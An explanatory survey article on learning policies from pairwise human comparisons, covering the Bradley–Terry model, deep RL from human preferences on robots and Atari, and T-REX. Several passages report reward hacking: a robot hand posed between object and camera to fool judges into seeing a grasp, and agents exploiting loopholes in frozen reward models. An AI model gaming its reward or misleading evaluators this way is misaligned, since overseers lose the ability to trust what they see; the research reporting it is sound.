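# Learning Policies from Pairwise Comparisons of Behaviour in Imitation Learning and Control

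## The problem and the basic model of comparisons

Learning from pairwise comparisons trains a robot or software agent using human judgements. A person watches two short pieces of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one, and an algorithm learns from many such choices how the agent should behave. The approach suits tasks where nobody can specify good behaviour exactly or demonstrate it well enough for the agent to copy. Researchers began developing it around 2011 on small control problems, and developers of large language models later adopted it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) credits it with a decisive role in directing those models towards human objectives.

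### Agents, policies and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. At each time step, the agent's environment is in some state (for a walking robot, the angles and speeds of its joints), and the agent picks an action, such as a torque for each motor. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions. It is usually a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs an action or probabilities over actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and a segment is a short part of a trajectory, often one or two seconds long.

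In ordinary reinforcement learning every step also yields a reward, a number r(s, a) that depends on the state s and the action a. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The aim is to find the policy π with the highest expected return, which Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write as

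J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where E stands for the average over the trajectories that π produces. The environment fixes the states, the actions and the way one state follows another. The reward has to come from a designer.

Designers often get the reward function wrong. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera shows no dirt, so it can earn the reward by covering the dirt up. It also describes a simulated cancer treatment in which an agent chooses drug doses. The patient's death ought to count as infinitely bad, but standard algorithms break down on infinite rewards, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite penalty.

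### What demonstrations cannot supply

Imitation learning uses demonstrations, which are recorded runs by a person or a program, instead of a hand-written reward. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form, trains a network to output the action that the demonstrator took in each recorded state. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the demonstrations are optimal, then trains a policy on that reward. Adversarial imitation trains one network to distinguish the demonstrations from the agent's trajectories, and a second, the policy, to produce trajectories that the first can't distinguish from the demonstrations.

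All of these methods suffer when the demonstrator is poor. A cloned policy copies the demonstrator's mistakes along with the skill and, as Yu and colleagues note, may act irrationally in situations that the demonstrations do not cover. Inverse reinforcement learning in its basic form assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally, so it interprets clumsy driving as a preference for driving that way. Even perfect demonstrations do not determine the reward, since a constant reward makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's. Adversarial imitation trains a policy to match the demonstrator's behaviour, and a policy that matches it exactly is no better than the demonstrator. Kaufmann and colleagues also point out that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

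Some tasks allow no demonstration at all. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of robots with many joints and bodies quite unlike a human's. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, worked with a single robot in a maze and with a pair of robots, as a step towards swarms. They point out that a person can hardly take the place of one small robot in a swarm, and usually does not know what each robot should do for the whole swarm to succeed. In such cases behavioural cloning, inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation have no demonstrations to learn from.

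### Judging instead of performing

A person who cannot steer a swarm may still be able to tell which of its two attempts was better, and a pairwise comparison requires only this judgement. The person could instead give each attempt a mark out of ten, which seems more informative because the comparisons can be worked out from the marks but not vice versa.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested that reasoning on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They ran seven experiments with 100 people each. Some participants gave a number, such as the distance between two cities, and others said which of two distances was larger. The researchers turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher. Direct comparisons had the lower error in all seven experiments, though the two groups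 should have done about equally well if people compared things by first scoring them in their heads. The error was 17% against 46% for city distances, and 6% against 18% for the areas of circles. Comparing was also quicker, with a median of 84 seconds against 305 for the city task.

The size of the advantage varied. When counting spelling mistakes, people who compared were wrong 40% of the time, compared with 46% for scoring and 50% for random guessing. Advertising taglines have no correct answer, so the researchers measured how often people disagreed with each other, which was 29% of the time when comparing and 31% when scoring. None of the seven tasks involved watching an agent behave. For that kind of task, Christiano and colleagues report only that comparisons were easier to give than scores in some domains. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized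 Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI judges. In a test on people's ratings of valence, arousal and dominance, three dimensions of emotional response, a scale built from five AI models' comparisons agreed with the human ratings better than direct scoring did, by 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points.

The drawback is that each answer carries little information. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it conveys at most one bit, while a score with a hundred possible values can convey up to 6.6 bits. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the large number of questions people have to answer when they train robots this way to this limit. For example, ten clips can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and 21 answers can distinguish only about 2.1 million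 of them, so no procedure can guarantee to sort ten clips with fewer than 22 comparisons.

Most comparisons yield less than the full bit. If the learner could already predict the answer with 99% confidence, hearing it adds 0.08 bits on average. Comparisons between behaviours of nearly equal quality are no better. Hirota and colleagues note that people struggle to choose between them consistently, so the answer is mostly noise. The most useful comparisons are those where the learner is unsure of the answer but the person has a clear preference.

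Whether many easily collected, coarse answers are better than fewer fine ones depends on how noisy each kind is. Shah and colleagues proved that, under standard statistical models of both kinds, the best achievable error is inversely proportional to the number of answers. Comparisons therefore give lower error when their noise is low enough, and the practical advice is to measure both kinds of noise on a few items with known answers before choosing.

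### The Bradley–Terry model

An algorithm needs a link between the choices people make and a quantity that it can optimize. Most methods use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Christiano and colleagues applied it to segments of behaviour. They fit a reward model, a neural network that gives a number r(s, a) for every state and action. Adding up these numbers over the steps of a segment A gives its partial return, R(A). The model then assumes that a person prefers A to another segment B with probability

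P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

Dividing top and bottom by exp(R(A)) turns this into

P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

which is the logistic function of the difference between the two sums. Equal sums give a probability of one half, and a widening gap brings it closer to 0 or 1. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle: the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

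To fit the reward model, the algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that the observed choices become as probable as possible. It minimizes the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the pairs that people have judged:

loss = −Σ [ μ(A) ln P(A over B) + μ(B) ln P(B over A) ]

Here μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0 if the person chose A, and the reverse if they chose B. For a tie, both are one half.

Suppose the reward model currently gives segment A a sum of 3 and segment B a sum of 2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. If the person chooses A, the loss for this pair is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the person chooses B, it is −ln 0.27, about 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to R(A) is 0.27 in size when the label agrees with the prediction and 0.73 when it disagrees, so an unexpected label has almost three times as strong an effect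 on the network. The average loss cannot reach zero if people are as inconsistent as the model of comparisons assumes. For a person who picks A 73% of the time, even a perfect prediction leaves an average loss of 0.58, compared with 0.69 for a prediction of 50%.

Comparisons only partly determine the reward. If both segments have k steps and we add a constant c to the reward of every step, both sums rise by kc. Their difference stays the same, and so do the probability and the loss. With 25 steps and c = 0.1, the sums in the example become 5.5 and 4.5, and the predicted preference is still 0.73. We therefore can't determine c from comparisons between equally long segments, however many we collect. Christiano and colleagues deal with this by rescaling the learned rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread before they train the policy. The constant is harmless when every run has the same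 length, since it changes every policy's return by the same amount. But if a run can end early, for instance because the robot falls over, a large positive constant encourages the agent to stay in the run, and a large negative one encourages it to end the run quickly.

Multiplying the rewards does change the prediction. Doubling them in the example gives sums of 6 and 4 and a probability of 0.88. The scale of the reward reflects how consistently people choose, and if the labels never contradict one another, larger rewards can keep lowering the loss indefinitely. The formula also does not determine which steps within a segment earned the reward, since a sum of 3 may come from one good step or from many mediocre ones. Only other comparisons of segments that overlap or resemble this one can distinguish these cases.

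The basic model assumes that people judge a clip by its summed reward. The later regret model assumes instead that they judge how far the actions fell short of the best ones available.

### Early experiments

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the field to two groups that started independently in 2011. In the method developed by one group, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, a robot carries out a policy, an expert ranks the result against earlier ones, and the algorithm fits a scoring function to the rankings. The robot then searches for a new policy that scores well and differs from those the expert has already seen, and the cycle repeats. In a simulated maze, Akrour and colleagues found that the robot reached the goal after showing the expert 39 policies on average, compared with 140 when the search used the rankings without a scoring function.

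The other group, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, ranked the actions available in a given state. Their program tried each action in simulation, followed the current policy to the end of the run, and compared the outcomes. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli noted the year after, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, that no expert took part and that the comparisons came from a reward function the program already had.

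The next step was to choose the questions more carefully. In *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), the agent picked the policy whose ranking was expected to bring the greatest gain. *APRIL* compared this method with inverse reinforcement learning on two small problems: driving an underpowered car out of a valley and choosing cancer drug doses. Inverse reinforcement learning started with an expert trajectory and found an optimal policy after about seven rounds on the car problem and two on the cancer problem. The comparison learner received one bit per round and caught up after about 15 rounds on each problem.

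Wilson and colleagues replaced whole runs with short clips, mostly ten steps long, that began in the same state. They kept a probability distribution over the policies that the expert might have in mind and asked about the pairs of clips most likely to change it. On the car problem, it took more than 500 random questions to match 50 chosen ones. On two of their four tasks, balancing a bicycle and swinging up a two-link robot, choosing the questions made hardly any difference.

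A program gave the answers in all of these experiments, so the results show that the learning procedures work but provide little evidence about learning from people. In the experiments of Wilson and colleagues, the program answered according to the same probability model that the learner used to interpret the answers, which is the most favourable case possible. The tasks were also small. Wilson and colleagues described each state by a handful of hand-made features. Akrour and colleagues generated features automatically by clustering the robot's sensor readings, but their scoring function was still a simple weighted sum.

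### Three choices that separate later methods

Later work differs first in who makes the comparisons. It may be a person, an AI model, or a scripted labeller, which is a program that answers from a true reward hidden from the learner. Scripted labellers are cheap and let researchers check the policy against the true reward, but they don't reproduce human errors, such as those caused by fatigue or misreading a clip, unless programmed to.

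Methods also differ in what they fit to the answers. Wirth and colleagues distinguish between fitting a policy, fitting a model that predicts which of two options wins, and fitting a numerical score, which a reward model provides. With a reward model, the agent can keep training by ordinary reinforcement learning on behaviour that nobody has judged, but it may exploit the model's errors. A direct preference method fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

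The remaining choice is when to collect the comparisons. Researchers gather offline comparisons before training, as a fixed set they can reuse. They gather online comparisons while the policy trains, which keeps a person busy for longer but lets that person judge new kinds of behaviour as the agent discovers them.

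## Simulated robots and Atari games trained on people's choices between clips

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied human comparisons to deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks learn the policy from large amounts of experience. Earlier experiments had controlled systems with about four degrees of freedom, while some of the team's simulated robots had dozens. The team's Atari agents learned from screen pixels.

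The main obstacle was how much experience such agents need. An Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, which would take a person more than 900 hours to watch. Christiano and colleagues asked for 5,500 comparisons between 25-step clips, so people saw at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the total, and the reward model scored the rest.

### Three processes that run at once

The system consists of three processes:

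1. The policy acts in the environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to maximize the rewards that the reward model predicts.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips from these runs and sends them to a person, who picks the better clip of each pair.
3. The system refits the reward model to the answers collected so far, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

The processes run in parallel. The policy keeps training on the current reward model while people are still answering, and switches to a new version whenever one is ready. Because the reward changes during training, Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient algorithms, which shift the policy directly towards actions with higher returns and had already worked with changing rewards in other research. For the robots, they also tuned the entropy bonus, a small extra reward for varied actions, so that the policy would not stop exploring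 too early.

Comparisons were more frequent early in training than later. On the robot tasks, a quarter of them showed an untrained policy moving at random. After T steps of training, the rate of comparisons was proportional to 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000), so it fell to half its initial value after two million steps and to a tenth after 18 million. The early comparisons gave the policy a usable reward to start from, and the later ones covered behaviour that appeared only once the policy had some skill.

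### A reward model for unreliable answers

People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. The basic Bradley–Terry model has no room for this, since its predicted chance of a "wrong" choice shrinks towards zero as the gap in reward grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which replaces the model's probability P with

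P′ = 0.9 P + 0.05

If the reward model gives clip B a 0.1% chance of winning and the person picks B by accident, the correction lowers the loss from 6.9 to 3.0. It also reduces the magnitude of the loss's slope with respect to B's summed reward from nearly its maximum of 1 to about 0.02, so the mistake barely changes the network.

The reward model is an ensemble, usually of three networks. Each network trains on its own random sample of people's choices, drawn with replacement, so their predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce. The system rescales each network's rewards separately before averaging them, so that a network with unusually large outputs does not dominate.

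The rescaling is easy to get wrong. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes how a programmer rebuilt the system the following year. Training failed for a couple of months because rewards and pixel values were normalized incorrectly, even though the reward model's accuracy at predicting choices looked fine throughout.

The system also uses the ensemble to choose which pairs to show people. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and keeps those on which the networks' predictions vary most. If the three networks give clip A a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred, either choice will contradict at least one network's confident prediction. If all three give it 50%, their predictions don't vary, so the pair ranks low. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation to the value of a question, but *Repairing Reward Functions with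 Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) still ranks pairs by the same variance in its baseline.

### Who answered, and what the agent could not see

Contractors unfamiliar with the algorithm gave most of the human labels on the standard tasks. For the robots, they first read a short description of good behaviour. The one-legged Hopper, for instance, was supposed to move to the right, and if two clips were about equal, contractors were to choose the one in which the robot was higher. For Atari, they first played the game for five minutes. In both cases, they then watched pairs of clips between one and two seconds long and answered "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". The system discarded the "can't tell" answers. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and a whole experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

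For comparison, Christiano and colleagues ran the same tasks with a scripted labeller that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, and also trained agents directly on the true reward.

The researchers had to alter the environments to make the test fair. In the standard versions, a run ends when the robot falls over or the player dies, so an agent that collects a positive reward at every step can learn to stay upright whatever people prefer. The researchers removed these endings and instead added a penalty to the true reward, which the agent could learn about only through comparisons. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen for the same reason. They also dropped the robots' penalty for large joint torques, because a person watching a clip cannot see torques.

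### Results on simulated robots

The eight robot tasks ranged from balancing a pole to running on four legs. Agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, though their training was less stable. Agents trained on 1,400 scripted comparisons did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because the reward model rewards any behaviour that usually precedes high reward.

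Depending on the task, human answers were between half as useful as scripted ones and equally useful, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where human labels clearly beat scripted ones. The contractors' instructions for Ant put standing upright first and speed second. The true reward, which the scripted labeller followed, also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful for training. People did better on Ant because they judged clips by a more helpful criterion, so the result is little evidence of how accurate their answers were.

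These comparisons between human and scripted labels are based on limited data. Each human curve comes from a single run, while each scripted curve on the robots is an average of five. An author, rather than a contractor, labelled two of the eight tasks. Single runs can also be unreliable. When the programmer who rebuilt the system reused settings that had once trained a dot to move to the centre of a square, they succeeded in only one of three repeats.

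Later work supports the finding that human labels are usable but slightly worse than scripted ones. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports average scores of 75.5 with human labels and 78.6 with scripted ones across seven sets of recorded robot data, over five runs each. The whole difference comes from two sets recorded from the same walking robot. Tests with human teachers are still small in this field. In *LEMUR* (2026), the researchers acted as the teachers, and each gave 200 answers in under half an hour.

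### Results on Atari

The results on seven Atari games were mixed. With 3,300 scripted comparisons, the agents came close to the performance of those trained on the true score in BeamRider and Pong. They also came close in Seaquest and Qbert, but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a good deal but never matched the agents trained on the true score. In most games, agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons did about as well as those trained on the same number of scripted comparisons, or slightly worse, and often about as well as those trained on 40% fewer scripted comparisons.

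The clearest failure was on Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks. The agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Scripted labels worked on the same game, so the human labels were probably the problem. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing to judge. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) also lists Breakout among the games where the system failed.

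In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on people's choices did better than one trained by the same algorithm on the true score. The agent scores by overtaking cars, which it rarely manages while acting at random, so the true score gives it almost nothing to learn from. The scripted labeller had the same weakness, but people tended to prefer any clip in which the car was making progress towards overtaking.

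### A backflip from 900 answers

Games and standard robot tasks already have a reward function, so they don't need human labels. Christiano and colleagues also taught behaviours that had no reward function. The simulated Hopper robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. In that time it accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). It took the team two hours to write a reward function by hand for the same trick, which multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a weighted sum of height and other motion terms. This function also produced a backflip, but a less elegant one.

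A two-legged running robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars, instead of passing them, from about 1,300. The authors made these comparisons themselves. There was no true reward to measure against, so the evidence is videos of the results. The programmer who rebuilt the system repeated the Enduro result with human labels, according to the project's code page, *learning from human preferences*.

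Another robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which made it look to the human judges as if it were grasping the object. OpenAI fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth. More comparisons from the same camera angle would not have helped, because the people were already answering consistently about what they could see.

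The team estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing, while five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage cost about $36. Researchers have since sharply reduced the number of comparisons.

### Which parts of the method mattered

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and retrained with scripted labels, 700 on the robot tasks and about 5,500 on Atari. Replacing clips with single frames on the robot tasks lowered performance considerably, and making up the difference would have required many more comparisons. Longer clips gave more information per answer but less per frame. People spend most of their time on a very short clip working out what is going on, but beyond a certain length, the time they need grows in proportion to the clip. The team aimed for the shortest clips in that range.

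The researchers also replaced comparisons with scores. The scripted labeller gave the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number. On the robots this worked much worse than comparisons, even though an exact total contains more information, probably because robot rewards vary widely in size. That makes them hard to predict, whereas a comparison requires only the right order. On Atari they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, and neither kind of label was consistently better.

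This result adds a second argument for comparisons. Shah and colleagues' participants gave noisier scores than comparisons, but the scores here had no noise. However, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) points out that comparisons require twice as much viewing for the same number of answers, because a person has to watch two clips to compare them but only one to rate it.

Choosing pairs by disagreement was the least convincing part of the method, since on some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found no gain from it and went back to random pairs and a single network, which was also faster to update.

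Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on later systems that store and reuse old experience. The pairs with the most disagreement often showed behaviour the current policy no longer produced. People's answers therefore improved the reward model in situations the agent did not encounter, which did little to improve the policy.

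### Adding demonstrations

People can only give useful comparisons of things the agent does. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, keys and traps, an agent that starts out acting at random almost never scores, so nearly every pair of clips is a tie. Ibarz and colleagues therefore first trained the policy to imitate a few recorded games by an expert tester, then collected comparisons of clips of its play. They alternated between training the policy and asking for more comparisons, up to 6,800 in total. They kept the demonstrations in the policy's training data throughout and added a loss term that favoured the expert's actions.

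In some runs they also paired clips of the early agent with clips of the expert and automatically marked the expert's as better.

Combining demonstrations with comparisons worked better than using either alone. With about 1,000 comparisons, the combination beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which are both hard to explore, comparisons alone led to no progress. In Qbert, demonstrations with about 1,100 comparisons beat 6,800 comparisons alone. A single recorded game was typically enough for a significant improvement. Demonstrations roughly halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

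Demonstrations hurt performance where the expert was weak. In Enduro, the trained agents easily exceeded the expert's average of 641 points, so training them to copy the expert's actions held them back. The automatic labels hurt performance in Breakout because the expert never used the best tactic, which is to tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball behind it. Even so, an agent trained on demonstrations and comparisons won at Pong by 19 points, while the expert lost by eight on average. The comparisons made this possible, since perfect imitation would also have lost by eight.

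Game scores also depended on the reinforcement learning algorithm, so they do not measure the effect of the comparisons alone. Ibarz and colleagues used an algorithm that estimates the value of each action instead of adjusting the policy directly. With scripted comparisons and no demonstrations, it scored 1,600 in Enduro, where the algorithm of Christiano and colleagues had scored zero, but 3,000 in BeamRider, where the earlier algorithm had scored 10,000.

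Most of these experiments used a scripted labeller. When contractors labelled the clips instead, results were similar in most games, better in BeamRider and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs, close to the error rate built into the reward model. In tests with artificial mistakes, errors at this rate seriously hurt performance only in Montezuma's Revenge.

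The rest of the gap came from well-meant answers. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, which the game's score does not punish, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured hitting the ball over winning points, so the agent could sometimes gain by missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. Encouraging progress had helped in Enduro in the earlier study, but here the contractors' attempts to do so often trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour.

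### Why the comparisons have to continue during training

In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The agents did poorly, and some behaved bizarrely. In Pong, one learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and its rallies repeated the same sequence of shots forever. The early clips came from a policy that hardly ever won a rally, so the reward model had learned only part of the goal. Leike and colleagues attribute the failure to the reward model's predictions about situations in which nobody has given feedback. If those predictions are too high, the agent seeks those situations out.

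Early comparisons might fail only because they show poor play, so Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a reward model from the end of a successful run would work. They froze the reward model from their best run on each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was updated throughout training. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse because it found loopholes in the reward model, so the predicted reward climbed while the true score collapsed.

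The frozen model's training data included good play, but a new agent takes a different route and reaches states that the first one never visited. Learned models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs like those in their training data. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) says this problem, known as distributional shift, is more severe for the reward model than for the policy. When comparisons continue, they correct loopholes that the agent starts to exploit. The person sees clips of the exploit and prefers the other clips, and the reward falls. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops of this kind during normal training, but lasting exploitation only with frozen models.

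Hu and colleagues found that when the number of questions is limited, it is also best to ask about recent behaviour. On simulated walking tasks, they first drew all comparisons from the policy's latest runs, and performance declined when they drew 20% or 50% of them from the whole of training instead.

A larger fixed set of comparisons does not solve the problem. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, gave reward models 52,326 scripted comparisons on each of three simulated robot-arm tasks. The models predicted unseen comparisons with 93% to 98% accuracy, but the policies trained on them failed:

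| Task | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded runs approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give higher rewards for a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, although the true goal was a distance of zero. The two rules gave almost the same rankings within the recorded runs. The new policy followed the learned rule and moved the spoon past the mouth to behind the person's head.

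Yet Tien and colleagues also found a case that online comparisons did not fix. Starting from a reward model fitted to a fixed set, they ran 50 rounds in which they sampled ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old runs, and retrained both networks. The reward model still predicted comparisons well, and the policy still performed badly. Performance on the scratching task did rise sharply once they gave the reward model a signal that indicated directly whether the robot had scratched, although the positions and forces it already received were in principle enough to determine this.

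## Doing better than the demonstrator with ranked demonstrations: T-REX

Collecting comparisons throughout training keeps the reward model up to date, but someone has to be available to make them. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation) in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. T-REX needs only a few demonstrations, ranked before training, and it often produced a policy that did better than the best of them.

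### What a ranking adds to poor demonstrations

Cloning, adversarial imitation and inverse reinforcement learning usually produce a weak policy when the demonstrator is weak. A ranking of the demonstrations gives the learner a direction in which to improve. Suppose a robot's three recorded runs cover one, two and three metres, and a person ranks them in that order. A reward for moving forward explains the ranking, and under this reward a ten-metre run would score higher than all three. Reinforcement learning can then search for a policy that makes the robot run that far.

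A ranking also rules out rewards that unranked demonstrations permit, such as a reward of zero everywhere, which cannot place one run above another. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) gives an example with three actions, in which the expert always takes the first. Watching the expert shows that the first action is best, but not that the second is far worse than the third, which matters if the environment changes and the first action stops working. A ranking of all three actions supplies this information.

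They also estimated how quickly comparisons narrow down the reward when it is a weighted sum of known features. Each comparison excludes the weights that would reverse it. If each one excludes half of the remaining possibilities, seven comparisons exclude more than 99%. This is optimistic because real comparisons overlap. For example, if run A beats B and B beats C, comparing A with C adds nothing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) also treats comparisons as linear constraints on the possible rewards, for demonstrators who fall short of optimal by no more than a stated amount.

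The same analysis gives a condition under which the learner is certain to beat the demonstrator on average:

J(best) − J(demonstrator) > e + 2d / (1 − γ)

J is the expected return under the true reward, and γ is the discount factor. The term d is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and e measures how much the states the new policy visits differ from those the best policy visits. With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, the last term is 2, so the demonstrator has to fall short of the best possible return by more than 2. A poor demonstrator leaves more room for improvement. Keeping d small is difficult because it covers every state, including those that no demonstration reached.

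### From 12 demonstrations to 6,000 comparisons

T-REX has four steps:

1. Someone ranks the demonstrations from worst to best.
2. The algorithm repeatedly picks two demonstrations and cuts a segment of the same length from each. It labels the segment from the higher-ranked demonstration as better.
3. It fits a reward model to these labels with the Bradley–Terry loss. The model scores states only, so the algorithm does not need to know which actions the demonstrator took.
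4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the learned reward, with no further labels.

In the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues used 12 demonstrations per game, which form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. From these they sampled 6,000 pairs of segments, about 91 for each pair of demonstrations, with each segment between 50 and 100 observations long. The extra examples help train a large network, but they contain no more human judgement than the original ranking.

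Some of the segment labels are wrong, because a poor run can contain a good stretch. A late part of a poor run may also show more progress than the opening of a good one. To avoid such pairs, the researchers required the segment from the better run to start no earlier than the segment from the worse run. This worked better than choosing segments at random, probably in part because it encourages the reward model to give higher rewards as the game progresses. In Enduro, the agent did not learn to score points when the reward model was trained on short segments, so the researchers used 2,000 pairs of nearly complete runs, keeping only every third to sixth frame.

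### Results on robots and games

The demonstrations in the main experiments came from partly trained reinforcement learning agents and were ranked by true return. For each simulated robot, the researchers prepared two or three sets of demonstrations of increasing quality and measured how far the trained robot travelled. The agent also received a standard penalty for large joint torques, which alone did not produce forward movement.

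T-REX beat the best demonstration in all three sets for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and for the one-legged Hopper. In the weakest HalfCheetah set the robot crawled, and T-REX learned a similar but faster crawl that covered 46.9 units of distance, compared with 12.5 for the best demonstration. With the strongest set, T-REX covered 143 and the best demonstration 90, while an agent trained on the true reward covered 199. With the strongest Hopper set, T-REX covered 15.8, close to the 15.9 of an agent trained on the true reward. On Ant, a four-legged robot, T-REX beat the best demonstration in the weaker set, covering 4.9 compared with 1.6, but with the stronger set it covered only 7.3, compared with 54.6 for the best demonstration. The learned reward also matched the true return less closely on Ant than on the other robots.

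On Atari, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. The table gives the average score from the best of three training runs. The last column comes from a later test in which Brown and colleagues gave an agent a reward of 1 at every step, whatever it did.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Constant reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 69 |
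| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −5.3 |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 624 |

An agent trained with the constant reward scores higher than the best demonstration given to T-REX in five of the seven games where it was tried, and higher than T-REX itself in Beam Rider. The constant reward teaches the agent only to stay alive, which is often enough to outscore a weak demonstrator. T-REX also partly rewards survival, because it maps every learned reward to a value between 0 and 1 before training the policy, so longer games tend to earn more. Beating the demonstrator therefore does not prove that the ranking taught the agent the goal of the game. Enduro and Seaquest provide better evidence, because an agent can survive indefinitely in those games by doing nothing. Breakout does too,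 because T-REX scored three times as much there as the agent trained with the constant reward.

The huge Qbert score needs similar caution. The agent learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the pyramid, which no demonstration showed. The learned reward predicted true scores poorly in this game, so the high score probably came more from the reinforcement learning algorithm than from the ranking. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games that neither side clearly won.

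In Hero, the player has to find a way through a maze while blowing up walls, rescuing people and destroying enemies, and T-REX scored zero. The pattern was similar when the demonstrations came from human novices. T-REX beat the best novice in Qbert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but scored 0 to the novice's 2,600 in Montezuma's Revenge and 551 to 1,360 in Ms Pacman, which also involve mazes and competing objectives. *SPLASH! Sample-efficient Preference-based inverse reinforcement learning for Long-horizon Adversarial tasks* (2025) points out that different sections of a long task are hard to compare with each other. Segments from two rooms of a maze, for example, may differ in many ways unrelated to skill.

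Imitation methods did worse than T-REX on the same games. A version of behavioural cloning that does not need the demonstrator's actions scored below the average demonstration in every game, and adversarial imitation beat that average only in Space Invaders. Brown and colleagues also compared T-REX with the results of Ibarz and colleagues, who had used demonstrations and 3,400 comparisons collected during training. T-REX scored higher in three of the seven games tested by both, even though its demonstrations were on average 38 times worse. Ibarz and colleagues scored far higher in Hero and Pong.

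### Mistakes in the ranking

To test how ranking mistakes affect T-REX, Brown and colleagues took the weakest set of Hopper demonstrations and repeatedly swapped neighbours in the correct ranking. T-REX tolerated rankings with up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. Swaps between neighbours are mild errors, since they mostly confuse demonstrations of similar quality.

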